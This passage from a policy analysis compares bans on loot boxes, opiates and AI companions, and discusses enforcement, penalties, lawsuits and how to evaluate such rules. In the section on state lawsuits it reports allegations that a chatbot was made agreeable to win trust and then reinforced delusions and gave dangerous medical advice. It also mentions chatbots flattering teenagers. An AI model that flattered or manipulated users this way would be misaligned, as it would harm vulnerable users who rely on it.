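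Xiao found that 82 of the 100 games took money for random rewards, as did 80 percent of those rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. In Western countries without a ban, around 80 percent of games do so. These results contradicted all three predictions he had made before collecting any data, which were that virtually none of the games would sell loot boxes, that virtually none of those suitable for children would, and that loot boxes would be rarer in Belgium than in other Western countries. He could also buy loot boxes in Belgium by using the British versions of games.

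The figure of 82 depends partly on what counts as a loot box. It includes simulated casino games, which pay out only in virtual money. Karhulahti (2022), in *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*, questioned how one game was classified, because players apparently had to buy a pass and then keep playing to earn the energy needed to open a box. A stricter definition would give a lower number, but the number would have to be much lower for the ban to look successful.

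Some large companies did obey the ban. Nintendo, Electronic Arts, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling loot boxes in Belgium, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*. PCGamesN reports that Activision Blizzard did not release *Diablo Immortal* there. As Karhulahti points out, nobody has established why other companies stayed, but there are some likely reasons.

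Some companies complied with Belgium's loot box ban partly because they had attracted attention. The regulator had named games from Electronic Arts, Valve and Blizzard in its 2018 report, so those companies could expect to be prosecuted first. Xiao's *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work* records that the companies behind *Empires & Puzzles* and *Roblox* acted within weeks of press coverage of his study. Companies that nobody had named ran much less risk. *What did players think about Belgium's 'ban' on loot boxes?* (Xiao and Denoo, 2023) explains that the regulator lacked the money to monitor the more than a million games on Apple's store alone.

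Another likely reason is how much revenue a company would lose by obeying. A publisher that sells a football game for €60 still earns that €60 if it removes the loot boxes, but many free mobile games earn most of their money from loot boxes. The fine for promoting illegal gambling in Belgium can reach €576,000. At that maximum, a company earning €100,000 a year from Belgian players would expect to lose money by staying only if its chance of being fined were above about 17 percent a year.

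Companies that stayed in Belgium also kept advertising there. Xiao, Petrovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games*, searched Meta's public advertising records for 372 games that earlier research had linked to loot boxes or simulated casinos. They found advertisements for 172 of them in Belgium and 174 in the Netherlands, which had no such ban. Some of these companies may have switched off loot boxes for Belgian players, but the ban clearly had not led many to leave the market.

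Players could get around the few restrictions companies imposed. Two of the games in Xiao's 2022 sample blocked purchases from Belgian internet addresses, but a VPN bypassed the block. At least 13.3 percent of Flemish teenagers who open paid loot boxes admit to avoiding restrictions. Xiao argues that the most dedicated players, who may be the most vulnerable, are the most likely to do this. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether problem gamblers in Belgium spent less after 2018. The restrictions must have prevented some purchases, since a few players complained in app reviews that they couldn't buy anything.

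Karhulahti warns against calling the law ineffective too soon. Finland has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003 without fining those who don't, and helmet use has slowly risen from 35 to 60 percent. But a game company has far more to lose by complying than a cyclist does, because its income may go to rivals that still sell loot boxes.

In December 2024 the regulator changed its mind and concluded that a ban on paid random items was "not desirable" and that safety measures would be better, according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*. A month later an Antwerp court confirmed that paid loot boxes are illegal. 4Nieuws' *Lootboxes* (2026) reports that a bill of November 24, 2026 would name them in the gambling law. That would remove any doubt about what the law means, but few companies can have stayed only because of that doubt.

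### The Harrison Act and addicted patients

The Harrison Act of 1914 was written as a tax and registration law rather than a ban. It required anyone who sold or distributed opiates or cocaine in the United States to register with the government, pay a small tax and keep records that officials could inspect. Unregistered people who had the drugs without a doctor's prescription, given "in good faith", could go to prison for up to five years. Congress chose this form partly because many people doubted that the federal government had the power to regulate medicine directly.

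The Act did not specify whether a doctor could keep prescribing morphine to an addicted patient who would fall ill without it. The Treasury Department, which enforced the Act, decided that this was not medicine and prosecuted doctors and pharmacists. The Supreme Court resisted at first, but on March 3, 1919, it ruled five to four that a doctor could not write prescriptions just to keep an addict comfortable.

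One of the two cases that day involved a Dr Webb, who sold more than 80 morphine prescriptions a week at 50 cents each. Courtwright thinks the ruling would probably have gone the other way if the doctor had been reputable and the doses small. In 1925 the Court overturned the conviction of a respected doctor who had prescribed four tablets. By then, few doctors wanted to risk prison over such patients.

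Most doctors and pharmacists obeyed, because disobeying could end their careers. Addicted people had few legal ways to get drugs. Dozens of cities opened clinics around 1919 to supply them, and New York's registered about 7,500 people in its first year. Federal officials pressed the clinics to close, and nearly all had done so by 1923. Many of their patients turned to illegal dealers, who charged far more. By 1928, about a third of federal prisoners were serving sentences for narcotics offences.

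The government opened a prison-like hospital for addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, in 1935. Hunt and Odoroff (1962) followed about 1,900 of its patients from New York and found that more than 90 percent became addicted again, most of them within six months. Long-term treatment with methadone, a legal substitute, began only in the 1960s.

The law hurt younger, poorer addicted people most. Many of them had started on heroin for pleasure, and the public had little sympathy for them. Courtwright describes how doctors and police often quietly let elderly, ill patients keep their morphine.

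Historians disagree about how far the Act reduced addiction, partly because nobody counted reliably. In 1919 a Treasury committee estimated that the country had a million addicts. Five years later, Kolb and Du Mez of the Public Health Service put the number at about 110,000, down from a peak of 264,000 around 1900, and credited the laws with much of the decline. The sociologist Alfred Lindesmith later argued that enforcement had mainly turned patients into criminals and created the illegal market.

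Courtwright's account supports parts of both views. Opiate use was already falling before the Act, and many of the older patients died. The registration rules probably helped prevent new cases by making doctors more careful. The benefit of refusing to supply existing patients is much less clear. The refusal couldn't prevent an addiction that had already begun, and it gave dealers customers who would pay almost any price.

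### The withdrawal of companion features in China

China's 2026 measures allow AI companions for adults but impose duties such as detecting emotional distress, intervening in a crisis and curbing addictive use (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). Several companies nevertheless removed companion features before the measures took effect on July 15.

Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?*, a South China Morning Post article, that on Friday, July 3, ByteDance told users of its chatbot Doubao that customised characters would go offline on July 15 because of "product function adjustments". The next morning, Alibaba told users of Qwen that it would switch off human-like and user-created characters on July 10. Those users would also lose their earlier conversations. But Doubao's users could view and export their chats until October 15, when ByteDance would delete them, according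 to Ma and Zhang (2026) in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*.

There is less evidence about Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (Bloomberg, 2026) mentions a Yuanbao notice but cites local media for it.

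ByteDance stayed in the companion business. According to the Bloomberg story, its notice directed Doubao users to a separate companion app. This supports the idea that the company wanted its main chatbot to fall outside the definition of a companion. One industry observer told Ma and Zhang that ByteDance may also have wanted to save money on features with little commercial value.

Some users objected on social media that they were losing a long-standing companion. There are no published figures on how many moved to the separate app, went to another service or stopped.

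### What users lose when a companion changes

A company can take away the character that a user is attached to without closing the app, by changing how the character behaves.

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role play for all users. The Italian data protection authority, citing risks to children, had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Many users wrote that their companion had become cold or was no longer the same person. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo et al., 2024) found that users who thought their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. In further studies, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend and expected to mourn its loss more than that of other products they owned.

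*Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024) surveyed 58 users of the companion app Soulmate about its closure in September 2023. Some were indifferent, while others described the closure as a death. Some tried to rebuild their companion on another service. People who volunteer for such studies or post about their companions are probably more attached than most users.

Losing a general chatbot can cause the same distress, even without a ban. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with what it intended as an upgrade. So many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's personality, that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

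None of these studies followed users long enough to show whether the grief lasted. It might pass in a few weeks, and some people might be better off afterwards. Participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues became slightly less lonely without chatbots, but they had agreed to the block and knew it would end. The late rise in separation distress in the trial by Kirk and colleagues is closer to what a ban might cause, because those participants were about to lose their AI for good.

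Two companies have softened the loss in ways that a law could copy. In March 2023 Replika restored erotic role play for people who had joined before February, but not for new users. A ban that exempts existing users in this way would prevent new attachments without breaking old ones, whereas American policy after 1919 did most harm to people who were already addicted. But it would also let people whom the product is harming keep using it. Character.AI limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then lowered the limit over several weeks before barring them from it in November 2025. No published study shows whether this made the change easier.

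### Where companion users would go

The closest thing to a test of a chatbot ban came in Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for four weeks from the end of March 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italians' use of tools for getting around such blocks rose significantly, and that software developers' output halved for two working days and then recovered. These people wanted help with work, but someone who wants to talk to an AI companion has at least as strong a reason to install a VPN.

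In most countries, foreign apps are the easiest substitute for a banned companion. China blocks many foreign services, so users there would need some technical help to reach them, but an American state that banned companions would have no such barrier. As in Belgium, the careful companies would leave and the others would pick up their customers.

Running an open-weight model at home would take more effort. Even if an attached user gave it her exported chats, the character would not be quite the same, because a different model writes differently. The home-made companion would also lack the safeguards of a regulated app. But nobody would send her notifications or charge her by the message, so for some users it might be less compulsive than the app it replaced.

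A ban can greatly reduce the number of users and still fail most of the people it was meant to help. Suppose that 5,000 of an app's 100,000 users are dependent on it. After a ban, 60 percent of the dependent users find a substitute, but only 10 percent of the others do. The total number of users falls by 87.5 percent, to 12,500, while the number of dependent users falls by only 40 percent, to 3,000.

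Whether dependent users are better off also depends on what they move to. If a share *d* of them switch to a substitute that is *k* times as harmful as the original, and losing the original does each of them harm *w*, measured as a fraction of the harm it was doing, then the ban helps them on average only if

*dk* + *w* < 1.

With *d* at 0.6, *w* at 0.2 and a substitute as harmful as the original, the total is 0.8, so the ban reduces harm overall. If the substitute is one and a half times as harmful, the total is 1.1 and the ban increases harm. Nobody has measured these numbers for AI companions. The formula also leaves out people who would have become dependent later but never start because of the ban. They probably gain the most from any ban.

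### When a ban works

Norway's ban had advantages that the others lacked. The table also shows how far AI companions share them.

| | Slot machines in Norway | Loot boxes in Belgium | Opiates in the US after 1919 | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the product hard to hide or copy? | Yes | No | No, a packet fits in a pocket | No, apart from toys |
| Are there few sellers to watch? | Yes, and only one after 2007 | No | Among doctors and pharmacists, but not smugglers | Among large apps, but not small or foreign ones |
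| Are good substitutes scarce? | Mostly, in 2007 | No | No, dealers sold the same drugs | No |
| Can dependent users stop without much distress? | Perhaps half of them | Unknown | No | Not the most attached |

AI companions come closest to Norway's slot machines in the number of sellers. A government could make the large apps and app stores obey a ban, which would stop many casual users and children from starting. A ban would do much less about people who are already attached, and those who stopped would bear the loss of a companion.

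A ban on one feature has a better chance than a ban on the whole product, because users can stay with the legal version. Replika's users were distressed when the company removed a feature they valued, but few people would look for a foreign app because theirs had stopped using emotional appeals to keep them from leaving. Norway's ban on banknotes in slot machines similarly made the machines less convenient to play, and turnover fell before any were removed.

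Talking toys are the only AI companions that resemble slot machines. They are physical objects that mostly reach families through shops and known importers, and a child who can't have a talking bear can still have an ordinary one. California's moratorium and New York's five-year ban therefore look more enforceable than a ban on companion apps would be. Both measures also come before most children have a talking toy.

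## Enforcing the rule and finding out whether it worked

Most loot-box sellers in Belgium ignored the ban because they had little reason to fear a penalty. Other measures can fail the same way, so a legislature has to decide who will check on sellers and how to penalize those who disobey. Britain left both the checking and the penalties to the video-game industry.

### British industry rules on loot boxes

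In 2022 the British government decided not to widen the Gambling Act. It asked the games industry to regulate itself instead, and said it would consider a law if this produced no results. Ukie, the industry's trade body, published 11 principles in July 2023 and gave companies a year to adopt them. According to the Royal Society, Ukie promised that app stores would remove games that broke the rules and that the games' makers would face severe fines.

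In *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, Xiao and Lund (2025) tested three of the principles on the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain. They used one list from January 2024 and another from July 18, the day the rules took effect. A researcher played each game for an hour and claimed to be 17 whenever the game asked for an age. The table gives the share of games with loot boxes that followed each rule.

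| Rule | January list (83 games) | July list (81 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Get a parent's consent before someone under 18 buys a loot box | 0% | 0% |
| Disclose on the app-store page that the game has loot boxes | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Give the odds for every loot box | 13.3% | 8.6% |

Even the 23.5 percent is generous, because customers had to tap "more" on the store page before they could see any of these disclosures.

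The industry could object to two of the results. Ten of the July games shut out anyone who gave their age as 17, and counting those as compliant would raise the first figure to 12.5 percent. But one of them, *Coin Master*, only asked players to tap a "confirm" button. Ukie also thought the test should count Apple's parental controls, which let a parent approve each payment. Xiao and Lund left these out because children usually buy game currency first and spend it on loot boxes later, so a parent who approves the payment may not know what it is for. The odds result is harsh in one respect. Of the July games, 63 percent gave the odds for at least one loot box, and some failed because of minor random items that few players would call loot boxes.

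The results on enforcement are harder to dispute. In June 2024 the researchers sent Ukie and the government a list of 81 games that broke the two disclosure rules, with evidence. After the rules took effect, all 81 were still on sale, and none had begun to follow both rules. Ukie had no power to fine a company or remove a game. It depended on Apple and the age-rating bodies, neither of which required parental consent. Apple had its own rule on disclosing odds, but *What are the odds?* points out that Apple also takes a commission of 15 to 30 percent on every loot-box sale.

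Individual complaints worked better. Xiao and Lund describe several companies that added a disclosure after Xiao complained about them to an advertising regulator, some before the regulator had ruled. A law can also make a company disclose more precise odds. Under the British rules, Electronic Arts gave the chance of some rewards as "<1%". When South Korea replaced self-regulation with a legal duty, the company had to publish a figure of 0.045 percent.

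### Seizures and published convictions under the 1906 Act

Salaried officials enforced the American Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a more orderly arrangement than the paid informers of the gin years, but the fines were low. In 1908, in one of the first cases under the Act, a jury convicted Robert Harper, who sold a headache remedy called Cuforhedake Brane-Fude. He paid $700, after reportedly making about $2 million from the product.

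The Act's two stronger penalties were seizure and publicity. Officials did not need a conviction to seize mislabelled goods that had crossed a state line, and a court could then order the goods destroyed or sold. A maker might ignore a $200 fine but not the loss of a full shipment. The Act also required the Department of Agriculture to publish court judgments, so that druggists and rival firms could learn which products had failed. By contrast, the British advertising regulator has settled many complaints about loot boxes informally, without publishing even the company's name.

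Publishing a conviction has little effect if newspapers won't repeat it, and medicine makers discouraged them with advertising contracts. Some contained "red clauses", named after the colour of their print, which cancelled a newspaper's advertising if its state restricted the medicines. In his 1905 series for the magazine *Collier's*, Samuel Hopkins Adams quoted Frank Cheney, the maker of a catarrh cure, telling other manufacturers that he had signed such contracts with more than 15,000 newspapers and that only one had refused. The clauses lost much of their force once magazines that did not depend on this advertising exposed them.

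For AI companions, the closest equivalent to seizure is removing an app from the stores, which may also hurt its existing users. Publishing inspection results would not hurt them in that way.

### Fines compared with revenue

New York's 2026 law allows civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and China's maximum fine is 200,000 yuan. A single penalty of either size would mean little to a large company.

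The New York penalty applies to each violation, however, so it can grow. The law doesn't define a violation, so a court may have to decide whether a company whose chatbot flatters one teenager 50 times has broken the law once or 50 times. If each affected teenager counted as one violation, a company could owe $25 million for 1,000 teenagers, which is nearly five months of Character.AI's peak revenue.

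A fine also has to make up for the cases that officials miss. Suppose a forbidden feature earns a company $1.2 million a year from New York teenagers, and the attorney general has a one-in-ten chance of catching it. To make the feature unprofitable on average, a successful case must cost the company at least $12 million. The New York State Senate's text lets a court order the company to give up its profits from the violation, but that would recover only $1.2 million. It would take 432 maximum penalties to make up the other $10.8 million.

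The court can also order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a company whose main asset is its model, that could be a much greater loss than the fine. Affiliated companies share the liability if they arranged their corporate structure to escape it.

Only the attorney general can bring these cases. Bot Mutiny reports that the bill originally let injured users sue for punitive damages. California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Private suits would matter most if the attorney general's office was short of staff or had other priorities. Allowing them could also lead to many claims over trivial lapses, and broad wording makes that more likely. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst whom Levy quotes, thinks several of New York's categories leave unclear where ordinary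 responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins.

### Lawsuits as a substitute for regulation

People harmed by an AI companion can sue under existing laws. In a product-liability case, the claimant has to show that a product was defective, for example because it had a dangerous design or lacked a warning, and that the defect caused an injury. The Florida judge who declined to hold that Character.AI's output is protected speech also let product-liability claims against the company proceed, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations.

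These cases can force a company to hand over internal documents that a regulator without inspection powers might never see. But many end before anyone establishes what happened. Early in 2026, Character.AI settled several suits over self-harm and suicide (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). A settlement may compensate a family, but it doesn't give other companies a ruling on which features are defective.

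Product-liability cases are also badly suited to ordinary compulsive use, and most people with that problem will never sue. A student who loses two hours of sleep a night has been harmed, but few lawyers would take her case, and it would be hard to prove that the app caused her poor grades.

State governments can sue on behalf of many people at once. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They accuse the company of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. In such cases, a state usually has to show that a business practice was unfair or deceptive, but it doesn't have to prove that the practice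 caused a particular person's death.

OpenAI's defence relies partly on averages. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's statement that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. Both figures could be true even if a small minority used it compulsively, and a teenager who uses it for homework may also confide in it at night.

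The states have reason to think such suits can work. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, equal to 720,000 maximum penalties under New York's law. It also agreed to stronger safety measures, but these bound only Meta. OpenAI said in its reply that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". A law is better than a lawsuit for setting industry-wide rules, although the threat of a lawsuit may persuade companies to accept a law.

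### Who gets the chats when a companion company fails

A lawsuit is of limited use against a company that can't pay, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. People with claims against a bankrupt company generally have to share whatever its assets bring in, and users' conversations were among Character.AI's most valuable assets.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the first offer for the platform, $10 million. The company had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the buyer would get the chats without users being asked again, and that privacy promises would end when the sale closed. The judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, and it named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

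Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) gives their main objections. The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It included sexual conversations, confessions to characters that posed as therapists, and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The company had said in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that in a test by two consumer groups, a "therapist" character promised that anything the user shared would stay between them.

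Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million for everything, including the brand, the apps and the AI models, or roughly $1.50 per American account. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the buyer will keep the platform running, chats will transfer so users can continue them, and no accounts or data of under-18s will be transferred. As of early December, the court had not yet approved the sale, and a hearing was set for December 7 and 8.

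Leaving out the minors' accounts only partly answers the most serious objection. If a 14-year-old registered as an adult, that account will presumably still be transferred. The buyer also gets the models, and Jones argues that the company may have built them from data it had no right to collect.

Deleting all the chats would protect privacy but take away adult users' companions, and some users would mind that more than the sale. A companion law could avoid this conflict by requiring companies to ask each user in advance whether, if the company fails, their chats should go to a buyer, be returned to them as a file or be deleted. If a user never answers, deleting the chats after a few months' notice seems the safest default, since the most attached users are likely to respond.

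### Measuring compliance before outcomes

California's main rules for AI companions and children start in July 2027, so there is still time to plan an evaluation. It should first check whether companies obey the rules. If problematic use doesn't fall and few apps have changed, the state needs better enforcement. If problematic use doesn't fall even though nearly every app has changed, the state probably needs different rules.

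Inspectors could open test accounts as 13- and 16-year-olds in spring 2027 and again that autumn. They would record whether notifications and memory were off by default and whether the app ended a session after an hour. They should also pose as 18-year-olds on the same apps, to see whether companies had applied the children's settings to everyone.

Xiao and Lund's study suggests that each round of evaluation should include some small apps that nobody has inspected. Of the games on their July list that researchers had examined before, 28 percent disclosed their loot boxes, but none of the 13 new ones did. Some companies had evidently complied because someone had checked on them, so evaluating the same ten famous companions every year would make compliance look better than it was.

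### Comparing California with other states

A fall in problematic use after July 2027 wouldn't prove that the rules worked, because companions might already be losing popularity, as spirits may have been before the 1751 Gin Act. Teenagers in states without such rules can show what would have happened anyway. Suppose problematic use falls from 4 to 3 percent of teenagers in California, and from 4 to 3.4 percent in those other states. The best estimate of the rules' effect is then the difference between the two falls, 0.4 percentage points.

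This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Surveys in late 2026 and early 2027 could show whether they were changing at the same rate beforehand. The main comparison should be between spring 2027 and spring 2028, because teenagers have more free time in July than during term.

Comparison states will be hard to find because New York and Oregon have their own laws, and Gluck expects that other states could copy California or New York when their legislatures meet in 2027. The researchers should list the comparison states in advance and drop each one when a similar law takes effect there. Companies could also use California's settings across the country because one version is cheaper to run. The survey would then show no difference between the states, even if the rules had helped teenagers in all of them. Test accounts in the comparison states would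 show whether companies had done this.

Another law complicates the evaluation. In September 2026, Governor Newsom also signed restrictions on addictive social media for teenagers under 16 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A 14-year-old who loses her usual feed may spend more time with a companion, or sleep better for reasons unrelated to companions. The evaluation could concentrate on 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the companion rules cover but the social media restrictions do not. Californians aged 18 and 19 would be a useful second comparison group, provided companies had not given them the children's settings too.

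### Whom to ask, and about what

The survey should include all teenagers of the chosen ages, whether or not they use companions, because the rules may change who uses them. For example, a group of 100 users might include four compulsive ones. If the new limits drive away 50 casual users and help one compulsive user to quit, three of the remaining 49 are compulsive. The rate among users has then risen from 4 to 6 percent, although fewer people have a problem.

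The questions also have to cover substitutes. A teenager may move to a general assistant, a foreign website or a model on her own computer, and records from the large companion apps would show only that she had left. Company records may also lack reliable ages, a problem that weakened the largest study of China's gaming limits. Questions about sleep, failed attempts to cut down and time with friends would show whether she was better off, whatever she used instead.

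### How many people a survey needs

Small changes in an uncommon problem are hard to detect. If the share of people with problematic use is *p*₁ in one group and *p*₂ in the other, the number needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the survey's power) and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level). For a fall from 4 to 3 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0291)/0.0001, or about 5,300 people in each group.

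That is the figure for ideal conditions. Each of the other rows in the table adds one complication.

| Situation | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Ideal conditions, with a fall from 4 to 3 percent | 5,300 |
| The rules reach only half of the problem users, so the rate falls to 3.5 percent | 22,700 |
| The questionnaire finds 90 percent of problem users but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else | 15,900 |
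| Researchers compare changes over time, with new people in each of four surveys | 11,300 |

The second row shows another reason to check compliance first. Halving the effect makes the survey needed more than four times as large, so poor enforcement could easily hide the effect of a rule that works. Following the same teenagers from one spring to the next would reduce the number in the last row, although some would drop out, and those with the worst problems might be the hardest to find again.

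Researchers also need a larger sample if people within a state resemble one another, for instance because they share schools, laws and local news. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, *ρ*. If researchers survey *m* people in each state, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 500 people per state and a correlation of just 0.001, the factor is 1.5, so the comparison group grows from 5,300 to about 8,000 people, spread over 16 states.

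A larger sample in California can't fully solve the problem, because California is only one state. With the same correlation, surveying every teenager there would give no more information about the effect of a state's rules than surveying 1,000 unrelated people. An event that affected only California, such as a widely reported death, could change teenagers' behaviour just when the rules began, and no number of interviews would separate its effect from that of the rules.

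Comparing changes over time removes the differences between states that stay constant. Other differences can vary over time, so researchers can calculate the change in every state and see whether California's stands out. If the rules did nothing and California was otherwise typical, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest fall among 20 states.

A random delay would give a much clearer answer. The legislature could let operators switch on the new settings in July for half of their child accounts, chosen by lottery, and six months later for the rest. Both groups would live in the same state and hear the same news, so about 10,600 teenagers might be enough. Half of the children would wait longer for protection, but the law already delays most of its duties by six months.

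Whatever the design, the state should decide beforehand what result would count as success. Before collecting data, Xiao and Lund decided that they would treat compliance below 80 percent as inadequate. They invited Ukie and the British government to set a standard in advance too, but both declined. Before the first survey begins, California's officials could publish the list of comparison states and the smallest fall in problematic use they would consider worthwhile.
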